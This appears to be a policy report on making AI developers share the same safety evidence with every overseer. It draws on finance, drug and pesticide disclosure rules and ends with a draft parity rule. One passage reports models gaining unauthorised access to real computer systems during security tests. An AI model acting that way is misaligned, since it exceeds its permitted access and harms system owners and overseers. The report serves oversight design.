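| Tests, including every repeat | The overseers asked about different risks | The missing tests have worse results than the shared ones |
| Model version | Development continued between submissions | The later overseer received an older, safer version |
| Safeguards switched on | One overseer was testing the model and the other its safeguards | The developer used results with safeguards on as evidence of what the model itself can do |
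| Prompting effort: attempts, time and tools | The overseers had different budgets or skills | The developer limited only the stricter overseer's attempts |
| Dates of each test and disclosure | The test finished after the first verdict | The developer had a bad result before the first verdict and sent it afterwards |
| Redactions | A secrecy rule covers the whole subject | The developer removed bad results on a subject and left good ones |

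The entry for safeguards should state whose use of the model they cover. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. But until April 2026 those filters did not run on its contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An overseer that recorded only "filters on" would have missed that they did not cover contractors.

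Differences in prompting effort can make two honest reports on the same model look contradictory. If the model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts, an overseer that tries once has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, and one that tries ten times has a 65% chance. Overseers should compare success rates per attempt, along with the time and tools allowed for each attempt, because a skilled team with special software may succeed more often than a novice.

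Dates can clear a developer as well as incriminate it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth from January. An overseer briefed in July would have had one fewer incident on file than an overseer briefed in September, and might have suspected the company of holding back the oldest one.

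Anthropic says its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant ones, which it found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. An overseer could check this explanation against the dates in the company's search records. The episode suggests that preparing a file for an outsider can uncover things the developer did not know.

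Documents need version dates as well. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet updated the public version to match the later one. METR listed how its two reviews differed, so readers could tell which version each opinion concerned.

### Separating strategy from drift and secrecy

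A single mismatch rarely reveals a motive, but several together may. Suppose one overseer has 12 test results, four of them bad, and another overseer is missing three of the 12. If the three were left out at random, the chance that all of them would be bad is 4 in 220, or about 2%. If only one result were missing, the chance that it would be bad is one in three, so a single missing bad result is no reason for suspicion.

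The 2% figure assumes that any three results were equally likely to be missing, which is wrong if a secrecy rule covers one subject. Such a rule can explain the gap only if the second overseer also lacks any good results on that subject.

The overseers should ask the developer to describe its secrecy rules before telling it which mismatches they have found. Otherwise, the developer can tailor its explanation to them. The overseers should also each ask for a written answer and compare what they receive.

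Version drift, meaning changes to the model between submissions, is easier to check. Drift should give the later overseer the newer version, so drift alone cannot explain why ENISA was testing Mythos 5 after its successor had come out. The most direct check is to run the same test on both versions. The mismatch did little harm if the results are alike, but if they differ, it matters whether the developer already knew this when it chose what to send.

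Lawful secrecy is harder to check because the overseers can't look at the hidden material. A statement about redactions helps if someone who has seen the material writes it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. After METR's review of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed three kinds of material METR had removed, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

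Such a statement covers only what the evaluator saw. If a developer withholds a report from the evaluator as well, the evaluator can still truthfully say that no redaction mattered. In important cases, the overseers could ask a third body with the right security clearance to read both files and report only whether the differences would change a verdict.

### Results that no overseer received

Comparing files cannot directly reveal a test that the developer showed to no overseer. Mie and Rudén acknowledge that their count would likewise miss a study withheld from both American and EU authorities. They also could not find studies that companies gave to the EU but not to the EPA, because they started from the American list.

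Comparing the lists of tests that two overseers have seen can give a rough estimate of how many tests neither has seen. Suppose one overseer has seen 40 tests, another has seen 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second overseer has seen 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If its 30 tests are also 60% of all the tests, there are 50 in total. The two overseers have seen 46 different tests, so about four are missing from both lists.

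This estimate assumes that whether one overseer sees a test is unrelated to whether the other does. A developer that hides its worst results from everyone violates that assumption, which makes the estimate too low. If the developer shows both overseers the same 30 favourable tests and hides ten bad ones, the lists will match and the estimate of hidden tests will be zero.

The people who ran the tests are a better source. Laboratories that test pesticides must keep records under Good Laboratory Practice rules, and government inspectors can see their lists of studies. Mie and Rudén propose comparing those lists, including studies that a company stopped early, with the dossiers companies submit to regulators. AI overseers could similarly ask outside testing firms which models they had tested and when, if the firms' contracts allowed them to answer. This would not reveal tests that a developer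 runs in-house. An overseer would learn of those only through a whistleblower, an inspection or a duty to record each test before it starts. The EU has imposed such a duty on new pesticide studies since 2021.

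## Requiring the same evidence for every overseer

A disclosure-parity rule requires a developer to show every overseer with a stake whatever it shows one of them, in the same form and at the same time. The rule tries to prevent differences in what overseers are shown. Two overseers who compare their files will usually find such differences only afterward, perhaps after both have given their verdicts. Financial and drug regulators have used rules of this kind for years, with very different results.

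### Telling every investor at the same time

In the late 1990s, American companies often told favoured stock analysts and large investors about coming profits before telling the public. Those who heard first could trade before everyone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice from October 2000 with Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure".

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) also expressed concern that analysts who depended on private tips from companies had a reason to write favourable reports. Some companies reportedly shut out analysts who wrote negative ones. A testing institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for early access is in a similar position.

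The rule applies when a company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, give important unpublished information to a market professional or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it. If they do so intentionally, the company must publish the information at the same time. If they do so by mistake, the company must publish it within 24 hours of a senior official realising what happened, or before the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later.

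The rule covers only "material" information, meaning facts that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. The SEC declined to replace this test with a fixed list. Telling an analyst privately that profits will match the forecasts would probably break the rule, even though the forecasts stay the same. But a company may give an analyst a minor fact, even if it happens to be the last one the analyst needs to reach a conclusion.

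Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so shareholders cannot sue over a breach of it alone. The SEC can order a company to stop, or ask a court for an injunction or a fine, but it must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The SEC added some of these limits because critics had warned that companies would stop talking to outsiders altogether.

The evidence suggests that analysts lost some of their advantage. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) found that after the rule took effect, share prices moved 28% less when analysts published their views, as one would expect if analysts had less private information to reveal. However, the boom in technology shares was collapsing at the time and American exchanges were changing how they quoted prices, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

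On average, companies kept publishing earnings information after Regulation FD took effect. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies published more forward-looking statements about earnings than before. *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) found an increase only for the current quarter, and more disagreement among analysts. *Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation* (Wang, 2007) found that some companies that had previously guided analysts in private began publishing their guidance, while others stopped giving any.

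Small companies seem to have suffered most. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) found in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* that raising money became more expensive for them, especially if they had complicated information to convey. Some information is hard to explain in a press release, and that probably includes AI safety evidence. A parity rule that discourages conversation could therefore leave every overseer equally badly informed.

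Regulation FD originally exempted rating agencies, so companies could keep briefing them in private. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) found in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* that rating changes moved share prices more after the rule took effect. If a parity rule for AI exempted one overseer, others might similarly give its verdict extra weight because they knew it had seen more. Congress removed the rating agencies' exemption in 2010, though a company can still brief an agency that agrees to keep the information confidential.

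Spoken hints have been hard to police. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's case against the software company Siebel Systems, whose finance chief had sounded optimistic in private meetings with investors. The judge thought the SEC had read too much into the finance chief's exact words. The SEC did better against AT&T, alleging that in 2016 three of the company's executives had called analysts at about 20 firms to get them to lower their revenue forecasts. AT&T, which had more than $160 billion in revenue in 2016, settled in 2022 for $6.25 million without admitting wrongdoing.

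Fines of that size can't explain why most companies changed their behaviour. A likelier reason is that publishing a forecast is easy, and thousands of investors are watching for signs that somebody else knew first.

The rule still leaves some investors better informed than others. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) uses one listed company's records of its private meetings with investors. Investors who had met the managers made better-informed trades, and the effect was strongest for hedge funds. These investors may have learned only small facts that the rule allows managers to share, or may have read the managers' mood. AI overseers could likewise receive identical documents and still be unequally informed if one of them had spent weeks inside the company, as METR did at Anthropic.

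### Opening the file to rival rating agencies

The SEC's Rule 17g-5 is a closer model for AI because it requires companies to share evidence with rival examiners rather than with the public. It covers structured finance, which includes CDOs and other bonds backed by bundles of loans. Before the financial crisis, the bank or other firm that arranged a deal gave its data to the rating agencies it had hired, and other agencies could rarely check whether the hired agencies' ratings were too generous.

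The SEC adopted its remedy in 2009 and required compliance from June 2010. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) explains how it works. Each hired agency keeps a password-protected website that lists every structured deal it has started to rate. The list directs other agencies to a second website, run by the arranger. The arranger promises in writing to post there everything it gives the hired agency, at the same time. The arranger keeps posting after the bonds are sold, for as long as the agency monitors them.

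The rule puts the legal burden on the hired agency, which may not issue a rating unless the arranger has given it a promise it can reasonably rely on. The arranger has a strong reason to sign, since the deal usually needs the rating. An AI regime could likewise bar auditors from giving an opinion until the developer had promised to share its evidence with the other overseers.

The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009) requires an unhired agency that wants the data to certify each year that it will use the data only for ratings and, if it opens ten or more files that year, will rate at least 10% of those deals. The SEC hoped that unhired agencies would publish lower ratings when a hired one had been too generous, which would make it harder for arrangers to push for inflated ratings.

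Unhired rating agencies have hardly ever used the data to issue unsolicited ratings. One trade body told the SEC before the 2019 amendments that very few of these agencies had even asked for access. Three others, CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, wrote in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) that they knew of no unsolicited rating that had resulted from the rule in 15 years. These three represent the firms that must post the data, and they want the SEC to abolish the duty, so they have an interest in calling it useless.

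Other evidence mostly supports them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Morningstar Withdraws Unsolicited Ratings on CMBS, Citing Lack of Interest from Investors* shows that Morningstar did publish some unsolicited ratings of bonds backed by commercial mortgages. It is unclear whether those ratings relied on data obtained under the rule, and Morningstar stopped publishing them because few investors wanted them. Outsiders cannot count exactly how often agencies open the files, because the SEC does not publish the access certificates.

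In National Mortgage News' *Unsolicited Ratings Encouraged More in Theory than in Practice*, Morningstar's managers explained the lack of use. Nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, yet an agency that publishes one must monitor the deal for as long as the deal lasts. Much of the data is confidential, so the agency can't cite it in its report. The file also contains only what the hired agencies asked for, which may omit something another agency's method needs. AI overseers could have the same problem, since a file that answers an auditor's questions about company procedures might be little use to an institute that tests for cyberattacks.

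The 10% condition probably made things worse. It was meant to keep out agencies that only wanted to browse, but browsing is how an overseer would find the deals that deserve a closer look. Six agencies are registered to rate these bonds. If each opened no more than nine files a year to avoid the condition, together they could look at 54 of the roughly 1,480 new deals, or less than 4%.

The number of deals comes from the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, which in 2024 put the total burden of the rule at 61,899 hours and $14.1 million a year. About 90% of those hours go on monthly updates for deals already on the market. The total comes to less than $10,000 for each new deal. By comparison, Griffin and colleagues' figures imply that an agency typically charged about $500,000 to rate a CDO before the crisis. Posting the evidence therefore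 costs far less than examining it properly.

The SEC's estimate omits conversations that no longer happen. Arrangers must post spoken information too, and Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict* describes websites that hold transcripts of arrangers' exchanges with the hired agencies. The three trade groups complain that legal restrictions often prevent them from recording calls. Writing up a call takes time, which arguably breaks the requirement to post "at the same time". Many of their members therefore communicate with agencies in writing or avoid the exchange. HousingWire's *SEC rule reduces CMBS info-sharing with ratings agencies* reported that firms managing commercial mortgages often did not return the agencies' calls.

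The rule may still have helped the hired agencies, which were going to read the file anyway. About two agencies rate each deal, and before the rule an arranger could tell them different things. Kevin Duignan of Fitch said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* that all the agencies were now getting the same information and knew it. AI overseers who already have to reach a verdict are more like the hired agencies than the unhired ones, so the lack of unsolicited ratings only partly indicates how these overseers would behave.

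Unhired agencies have also published commentary, which takes less work than a full rating. S&P disagreed with Moody's over a mortgage deal in 2010. Fitch later criticised bonds backed by rented houses, although nobody had hired it to rate those deals. It thought the rents were too low relative to the debt for owners to be sure of refinancing, and would not have rated the bonds above single-A, while some hired agencies gave AAA. Unhired agencies seem to have based much of this commentary on public data, and they may exaggerate a rival's mistakes. But an overseer that can publish a short note is more likely to voice disagreement than one that must produce a complete verdict.

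Equal access also did little to stop rating shopping. Morningstar concluded that arrangers still tightly controlled which agencies they hired, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies*.

### The same drug and the same dossier

Many drug regulators rely on foreign reviews, which could mislead them if the company is selling a different product in their country. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) therefore asks relying authorities to check that the product is essentially the same as the one the first authority approved. The composition, strength, manufacturing process, ingredient suppliers, supporting studies and approved uses should match. The company and the relying authority should assess the effect of any difference.

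A WHO (2018) procedure shows how authorities can check whether a company gave them the same evidence. It covers drugs that a strict regulator has already approved, and requires the manufacturer to let the authorities exchange information about the product. According to one appendix, an authority relying on that approval may receive the registration dossier, the first regulator's full assessment and inspection reports, and details of later changes to the drug. Under another appendix, companies are to explain any difference between the dossier they submit to this authority and the one they gave the first regulator. Some differences are expected, such as extra data on how long the drug lasts in a hot climate.

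Under a similar duty, Anthropic could still have given ENISA the older Mythos 5 after releasing Mythos 5.1, but it would have had to explain how the two versions differed. Requiring such an explanation is more practical than requiring identical files, because overseers can have good reasons for wanting different material.

Drug companies accept this kind of sharing if regulators can keep the information confidential. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* (2025), which gives the industry's view, argues that effective reliance depends on regulators handling the shared dossier and unpublished assessment reports securely.

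It is hard to say how well the duty works, because counting unexplained differences would require access to the confidential dossiers. Kashoki and colleagues found that even the American and European agencies sometimes receive different clinical data on the same drug.

Drug companies must also tell regulators about bad news from abroad. EU law requires a company applying to sell a drug to report any refusal, inside or outside the EU, with the reasons, and to keep this information up to date. US applicants must list the countries where the drug is under review or has been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness, but they need not list refusals. Since 2018 Canada has given companies 72 hours to report certain foreign safety actions, such as a recall or a suspension.

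A duty to report only foreign regulators' decisions would have missed Servier's own withdrawal of the French drug Mediator from Spain and Italy. Servier sold the drug for diabetes, though doctors often prescribed it for weight loss, and it damaged some patients' heart valves. The company stopped selling it in those two countries, reportedly for commercial reasons, several years before France suspended it in 2009. The EU tightened its law in 2012, and companies must now give their reasons when they withdraw a drug and report withdrawals outside the EU that they make on safety grounds.

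The law still depends on companies giving their reasons honestly. The European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for breaking certain duties related to drugs approved for the whole EU, including the duty to submit a complete and accurate application. An AI developer could similarly call a cancelled release in one country a business decision, and other overseers would need to see its internal test results to know whether that was true.

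### Why some overseers read the file and others ignore it

The table compares these rules with the EU's duty to submit pesticide studies. Companies broke that duty in about a quarter of the cases Mie and Rudén examined.

| Duty | Who has a reason to read the evidence? | Who pays for the reading? | What happens after a breach? | Does it cover conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation FD | Investors with money at stake | The investors | An SEC case, often with a modest fine | Yes, if the information is material |
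| Rule 17g-5 | Hired agencies, but rarely unhired ones | The arranger pays hired agencies; nobody pays the others | The hired agency may lose the right to rate the deal | Yes, all of them |
| EU drug applications | The regulator that must decide | Largely the applicant, through fees | Possible refusal or a large fine | Mainly documents |
| EU pesticide dossiers | The regulators that must decide | Applicants' fees and public funds | No known penalty for a missing study | Mainly documents |

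A disclosure rule seems to need readers who have a reason to study the evidence, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough. Pesticide regulators had to reach a decision and used the missing studies once they received them, yet companies had left those studies out at little risk. Arrangers posted the evidence for unhired rating agencies, but the agencies gained nothing by studying it. Four rules from different industries can't prove which condition matters most, but they show that a rule can be ineffective if companies can omit evidence at little risk or if readers have no reason to study it.

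Overseers can partly make up for a small penalty by reading more of what developers submit. Suppose a developer gains 1 from leaving a bad result out of one overseer's file if nobody notices, and loses 20 if someone does. Leaving it out is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 5% (1/21). If the developer would lose only 1, leaving it out is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 50%. Overseers backed by a serious penalty can therefore rely on random spot checks, if the checks are good enough to find what is missing.

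Those checks still need funding. The EU AI Office and the American testing centre are both small, and a parity rule could leave them with far more evidence than they can examine. Developers' fees could pay for more staff, as they do at drug regulators. But the fees should go to a body that the developer cannot replace, or they will create the same pressure to be lenient that rating agencies faced.

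Overseers would also need to share what they learn from using a model directly. A rule that covered only documents would still allow a developer to let an institute run a model with its safeguards off while giving an auditor only a printed summary. To treat them equally, the developer would have to offer both the same version of the model, with the same settings and limits on use, even if only one had the skill to make use of it.

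Briefings are harder to equalise. Regulation FD allows a short delay after an unintentional disclosure, while Rule 17g-5 requires everything said to be posted immediately, and people stopped returning calls. Sending the other overseers a written note within a day, listing any new facts or results, would probably discourage less conversation than immediate posting. But an overseer that only reads the note cannot ask a follow-up question, so the developer should invite the other overseers to any briefing that could change a verdict.

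## Requiring a record of every test and every application

A disclosure-parity rule covers only what a developer has shown to at least one overseer, so it doesn't cover a test result that the developer showed to nobody, or a refusal that only the developer and one auditor know about. Overseers can ask for these only if they know they exist, so someone has to record each test and each application before anyone knows its outcome.

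### Announcing a study before it starts

Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of each study they commission to support an EU application for a pesticide, food additive or similar product. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) added this duty to the EU's general food law as Article 32b. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates.

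Laboratories in the EU must send their own notice of the same study, according to slides from EFSA. A company can therefore hide a study there only if the laboratory also stays silent. Laboratories elsewhere have this duty only if their country has agreed to it, so the check is weaker for them.

EFSA must reject an application that relies on a study EFSA was not notified of, or that omits one it was notified of, unless the company has a good reason. A company can't know in advance which studies will turn out well, so it has to notify EFSA of every study it might want to use, and it then can't drop the ones that turn out badly. The company may apply again after a rejection, but EFSA waits six months after receiving the missing notice or study before it starts checking the new application.

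Companies and laboratories had notified 26,473 studies by November 2024, or about 140 a week, according to EFSA (2024). The penalty has visibly affected novel foods, which are foods that Europeans did not eat much before 1997. The trade publication Meat-Milk counted 51 applications under the new rules, of which EFSA had checked 19 and rejected ten, all because of study notices. In six cases the company had notified a study only after the study began. NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023) reported that EFSA had ended more than half of all new applications, but that probably means more than half of those it had checked.

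NutraIngredients blamed the rejections on confusion about which studies companies had to notify, and EFSA has since clarified its guidance. Neither publication mentions a company hiding a bad result. The rule may have deterred some companies from trying to hide one, but the number of rejections cannot show whether it did.

The rule also has a gap, because it covers only studies meant to support an EU application. A company could argue that it commissioned a test only for American regulators, which may explain some of the missing pesticide studies. In November 2025 the EU adopted a broader law on chemicals data, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455*. According to EU Monitor, the proposal for that law called for similar records of the studies that companies commission or carry out under EU chemicals law.

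### What trial registration changed

Clinical trials offer better evidence on whether registers work, because researchers can compare what a regulator saw with what everyone else saw. A company seeking US approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, which receives the plans before the trials start. Doctors mostly see the trials published in journals.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded,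 when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did. Journal editors may have turned down some of the negative trials, so the companies were not necessarily to blame for every gap.

The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post basic results.

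A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% of the older negative trials, which were counted slightly differently. The published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect about half as much as they had the older drugs' effect.

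Their list of trials contains more direct evidence that registration helped. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number. Six of those were published as negative, and the other two were published together in a paper that stressed a positive result. Only one of the seven without a number was published. The unregistered trials were probably older, so lawsuits and bad publicity that came at the same time as registration may explain part of the difference.

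A register should record each test's scoring method and pass mark in advance, as well as the test's existence. The paper that combined two negative trials used a different method to account for patients who dropped out than the main analysis the FDA had relied on, and the combined result became statistically significant. Without an advance record, an AI developer could similarly change how it scores a test after seeing the answers.

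Turner and colleagues note that American authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected, and that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or never. The journals' announcement and EFSA's rejections suggest that refusing to consider unregistered work is a more practical penalty than a fine, as long as the journal or agency actually refuses.

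### How a register repairs the best-of-five error

A register would also correct the error that arises when a developer runs a test five times and shows only the best result. In that example, half of all models are safe. A safe model passes each run 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and the strict overseer needs to be 80% confident that a model is safe. If a register shows the overseer the results of all five runs, it should approve only models that pass at least four, because four passes make it 98% confident and three only 59%.

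| What the strict overseer sees | Safe models it approves | Unsafe models it approves |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with no hidden repeats | 90% | 20% |
| The best of five, which it takes for the only run | Almost 100% | 67% |
| All five runs | 92% | 0.7% |

With the full record, the repeats make the overseer's verdict more accurate than a single run would, provided the runs are independent.

The register doesn't need to contain the results, as long as the overseer can ask for them. An overseer that knows about five runs and receives one result can withhold approval until it gets the other four. Grossman's argument that silence implies bad news applies here because the overseer knows the developer has something to disclose.

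Developers may still claim that some runs never finished. Suppose a model passed three runs and the developer stopped the other two early. If the developer stopped them for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a power cut, the overseer should be 99% confident, but if it stopped them because the model was failing, the overseer should be only 59% confident and should refuse. The register therefore needs to record when and why a run stopped, and an overseer should probably count an unexplained stop as a failure.

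### When knowing that a rating exists is enough

The same reasoning applies to verdicts that a firm obtains and then hides. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models a bond issuer that can buy preliminary ratings from two agencies and choose which to publish. The agencies are honest but sometimes wrong. If investors can see which agencies the issuer has bought ratings from, the issuer has to publish all of them, because investors will assume that a missing rating is bad. Requiring issuers to disclose that a rating exists may therefore have the same effect as requiring them to publish it.

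If investors can't see those contacts, hiding a bad rating becomes worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of projects are good and each rating is right 90% of the time. If nothing is hidden, one good rating should make investors 86% confident that a project is good. But an issuer with one good rating buys a second 68% of the time and hides it if it is bad, so investors who see a single good rating should be only 71% confident. Their estimates are right on average, but some bad projects get funded, and issuers that stopped after one rating are also trusted less.

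Agencies are unlikely to solve this problem themselves. In the model, an agency can charge more for a rating that the issuer can hide, so secrecy can persist even when agencies are free to choose openness. The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose preliminary ratings but never adopted the proposal. Rules that took effect in 2015 cover only ratings that the issuer chose to buy and publish. An auditor of an AI company may have the same commercial reason to keep preliminary opinions private.

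### Rules on repeat applications

Under Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer may choose its notified body but may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier application that another body refused or that it withdrew before a decision. The notified body must also tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws. Without these duties, a company that expected a refusal could withdraw and apply to another body that didn't know about the first application.

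Article 53 covers applications but not enquiries. The reporters who invented a fictitious hip implant asked 14 notified bodies for quotations, and a real company could still do the same to find the most accommodating body. Such enquiries serve the same purpose as preliminary ratings. Recording every phone call would be excessive, but a register for AI could include an enquiry once the developer has shared evidence about a particular model or the overseer has given an opinion on it.

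The AI Act has similar rules for the high-risk AI systems that notified bodies assess under Annex VII, including some biometric identification systems. The annex requires the provider to declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals, and about approvals if another body asks.

Those rules don't apply to general-purpose models because they don't need a certificate from a notified body. Their developers answer to the EU AI Office, and the outside evaluators and auditors they hire don't act as notified bodies. A developer can therefore approach several auditors without having to declare anything. Even for high-risk systems, the law lets many providers assess themselves, so the rules on repeat applications cover only a minority of these systems.

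American officials considered a similar duty for researchers and companies seeking ethics review of medical studies. In 1998 the health department's inspector general had heard of a few cases in which researchers or companies who disliked one board's review went to another without telling it about the first. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) asked for comments on requiring researchers and companies to disclose earlier reviews, and FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) withdrew the idea. Most of the 55 comments reported little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice. Many also predicted extra work and delays, especially for studies at several sites. A second federal office said it had no reason to think that the practice was regular.

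The FDA concluded that shopping either did not occur or was not serious enough to justify a rule. A lack of first-hand knowledge was weak evidence for this conclusion, because a board cannot report an earlier refusal it doesn't know about, and the companies, which would have known, had little reason to volunteer the information. Three years later, Kutz told Congress how investigators had got a fake trial past one of three boards. This showed that shopping could work, but not how often anyone tried it.

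The 2002 notice also raised design questions that apply to AI. A register that lists only refusals may lead boards to think that refusals are more reliable than approvals. If it lists every verdict without reasons, a later board may follow a respected board's mistaken verdict. The FDA therefore asked whether boards should also share their reasons and their members' expertise, although boards generally did not have to record why they approved a study. It also pointed out that a board might learn of another board's refusal only after approving the same study. The board could still use that information at its next review, and an AI overseer with the right to reopen a decision could do the same.

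Enforcement would have been difficult because only the boards, not the FDA, would have received the disclosures. The agency would rarely have known about an earlier review that a company failed to mention. Inspections could not have filled this gap. The GAO has since reported that there are about 2,300 boards in the United States and that one of the agencies that oversee them aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year. Omissions would have been much easier to find if the boards themselves had reported to a central register.

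American banking law goes beyond disclosure. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars a bank from changing its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or has an agreement with its supervisor about a serious problem. The bank may still switch if the new federal supervisor sends the current one a plan for dealing with the problem and the current one does not object within 30 days. The current supervisor must also tell the new one what it knows about any investigation likely to lead to such an order.

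A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from changing auditors while a serious finding is unresolved, unless the old auditor hands over its file and the new one explains how it will deal with the finding. The banking rule still lets a healthy bank switch regulators in the hope of a better rating, so it addresses only part of the problem Rezende found.

### When publishing refusals backfires

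Farhi and colleagues found that publishing refusals can leave customers knowing less. To see why, suppose half of all AI models are strong and half are adequate. A developer earns 100 if customers know its model is strong, 50 if they know it is adequate, and 75 if they can't tell. A demanding auditor passes only strong models, while an easier one passes both. A refusal causes a delay that reduces what the developer can earn by a tenth.

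If refusals are secret and everyone else goes straight to the easier auditor, a developer that tries the demanding one first earns 100 half the time and 67.5 otherwise, an average of 83.75. This average is more than the 75 it would earn by going straight to the easier auditor, so every developer tries the demanding one first. Customers then realise that anyone with the easier certificate has failed the harder test, and developers' average earnings fall to 72.5.

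If refusals are public, a developer that tries the demanding auditor first can expect to earn only 72.5, so developers go straight to the easier auditor and earn 75. They are better off, but customers can no longer tell strong models from adequate ones.

Farhi and colleagues find that demanding certifiers would not agree among themselves to publish refusals, because doing so would make them less attractive to sellers. A rule would therefore have to require publication. Sangiorgi and Spatt are more optimistic about the effects of such openness, partly because the two agencies in their model are equally demanding, so an issuer cannot switch to an easier one.

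An AI register could avoid much of the harm if the refusals were visible only to overseers, since a refused developer would then have less to fear from its customers' reaction. Legally requiring developers to apply to a demanding overseer would also help, because they could not then avoid a refusal by never applying.

### What counts as a test

The novel-food rejections show what can happen when companies are unsure what they have to register. The problem would be greater for AI. EFSA receives about 140 notices a week from several industries. A single AI developer might run thousands of evaluations a week, too many for anyone to read a separate notice for each, and many of them would be automatic checks on a model still in training.

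A developer could instead register its test plans. If it runs 20 sets of tests five times each on 50 snapshots of a model, it has 5,000 runs but needs only 20 entries, one for each set. Each entry would list the snapshots, the number of repeats, the safeguards in place and the scoring method. Software could log the individual runs. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for security incidents suggests that a large developer can keep and search records on this scale.

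An overseer could check the log by picking runs at random from a separate source, such as records of computing time, and looking for them in the log. If the developer had left out 50 of its 5,000 runs, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it had left out only five, the chance would be about 27%. Sampling can therefore catch a developer that routinely leaves out bad results but will often miss one that leaves out only a few, so an overseer should check every run of the tests that matter most to its verdict.

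The record should include informal trial runs, although Mie and Rudén left pilot studies out of their count. A developer could use unrecorded runs to choose a test it already knew the model would pass. For example, a test might have ten versions, and an unsafe model might have a 20% chance of passing each one, with the same result every time it repeats that version. The developer tries all ten informally and registers one that the model passed. An unsafe model has an 89% chance of passing at least one version, so a pass on the registered version justifies only 53% confidence, even though the register shows one test and one pass. If the overseer picks the version after the developer registers the test, a pass justifies 82% confidence again.

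Informal runs should therefore go into the log even if they need no plan. It is harder to decide which tests need a plan in advance. The EU's food rule goes by the purpose of the study, but an AI developer could easily say afterwards that a bad result came from an experiment it never meant to rely on. A test's subject and timing are easier to check than its purpose. For example, a register could require a plan for every test of cyberattack or biological weapons ability on any snapshot from the last two months before release. This would miss a bad result from an earlier snapshot, but if the danger were still there, the later tests should also find it, unless the developer had since trained the model to pass them.

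## Writing and testing a parity rule for frontier AI

A register shows overseers which tests exist, but they also need a right to the results, time to use them and a way to revise their decisions. The draft rule below combines these. A legislature could enact it, and an auditor or a testing institute could copy parts of it into a contract.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | These duties begin when a developer first gives any overseer test results, access or a briefing on a model. |
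| Overseers | The duties cover every overseer on a public list. An overseer may join if it has legal authority over the model or an agreement to examine it, and can keep evidence secure. |
| Content | Each listed overseer receives the same test results, model version, safeguard settings, offer of access time and notes of briefings. |
| Timing | The developer sends evidence to all of them on the same day. No approval takes effect before a common date. |
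| Test register | The developer records each test plan in advance and logs every run, including any it stops. |
| Past submissions | The developer lists every overseer that has seen evidence on the model or given an opinion on it, with the outcome. |
| Reopening | If important new evidence arrives, an approval lapses after 30 days unless the overseer confirms it. |
| Exceptions | The developer may withhold or delay evidence for security reasons only by subject, for a fixed time, and with an entry in a log. |
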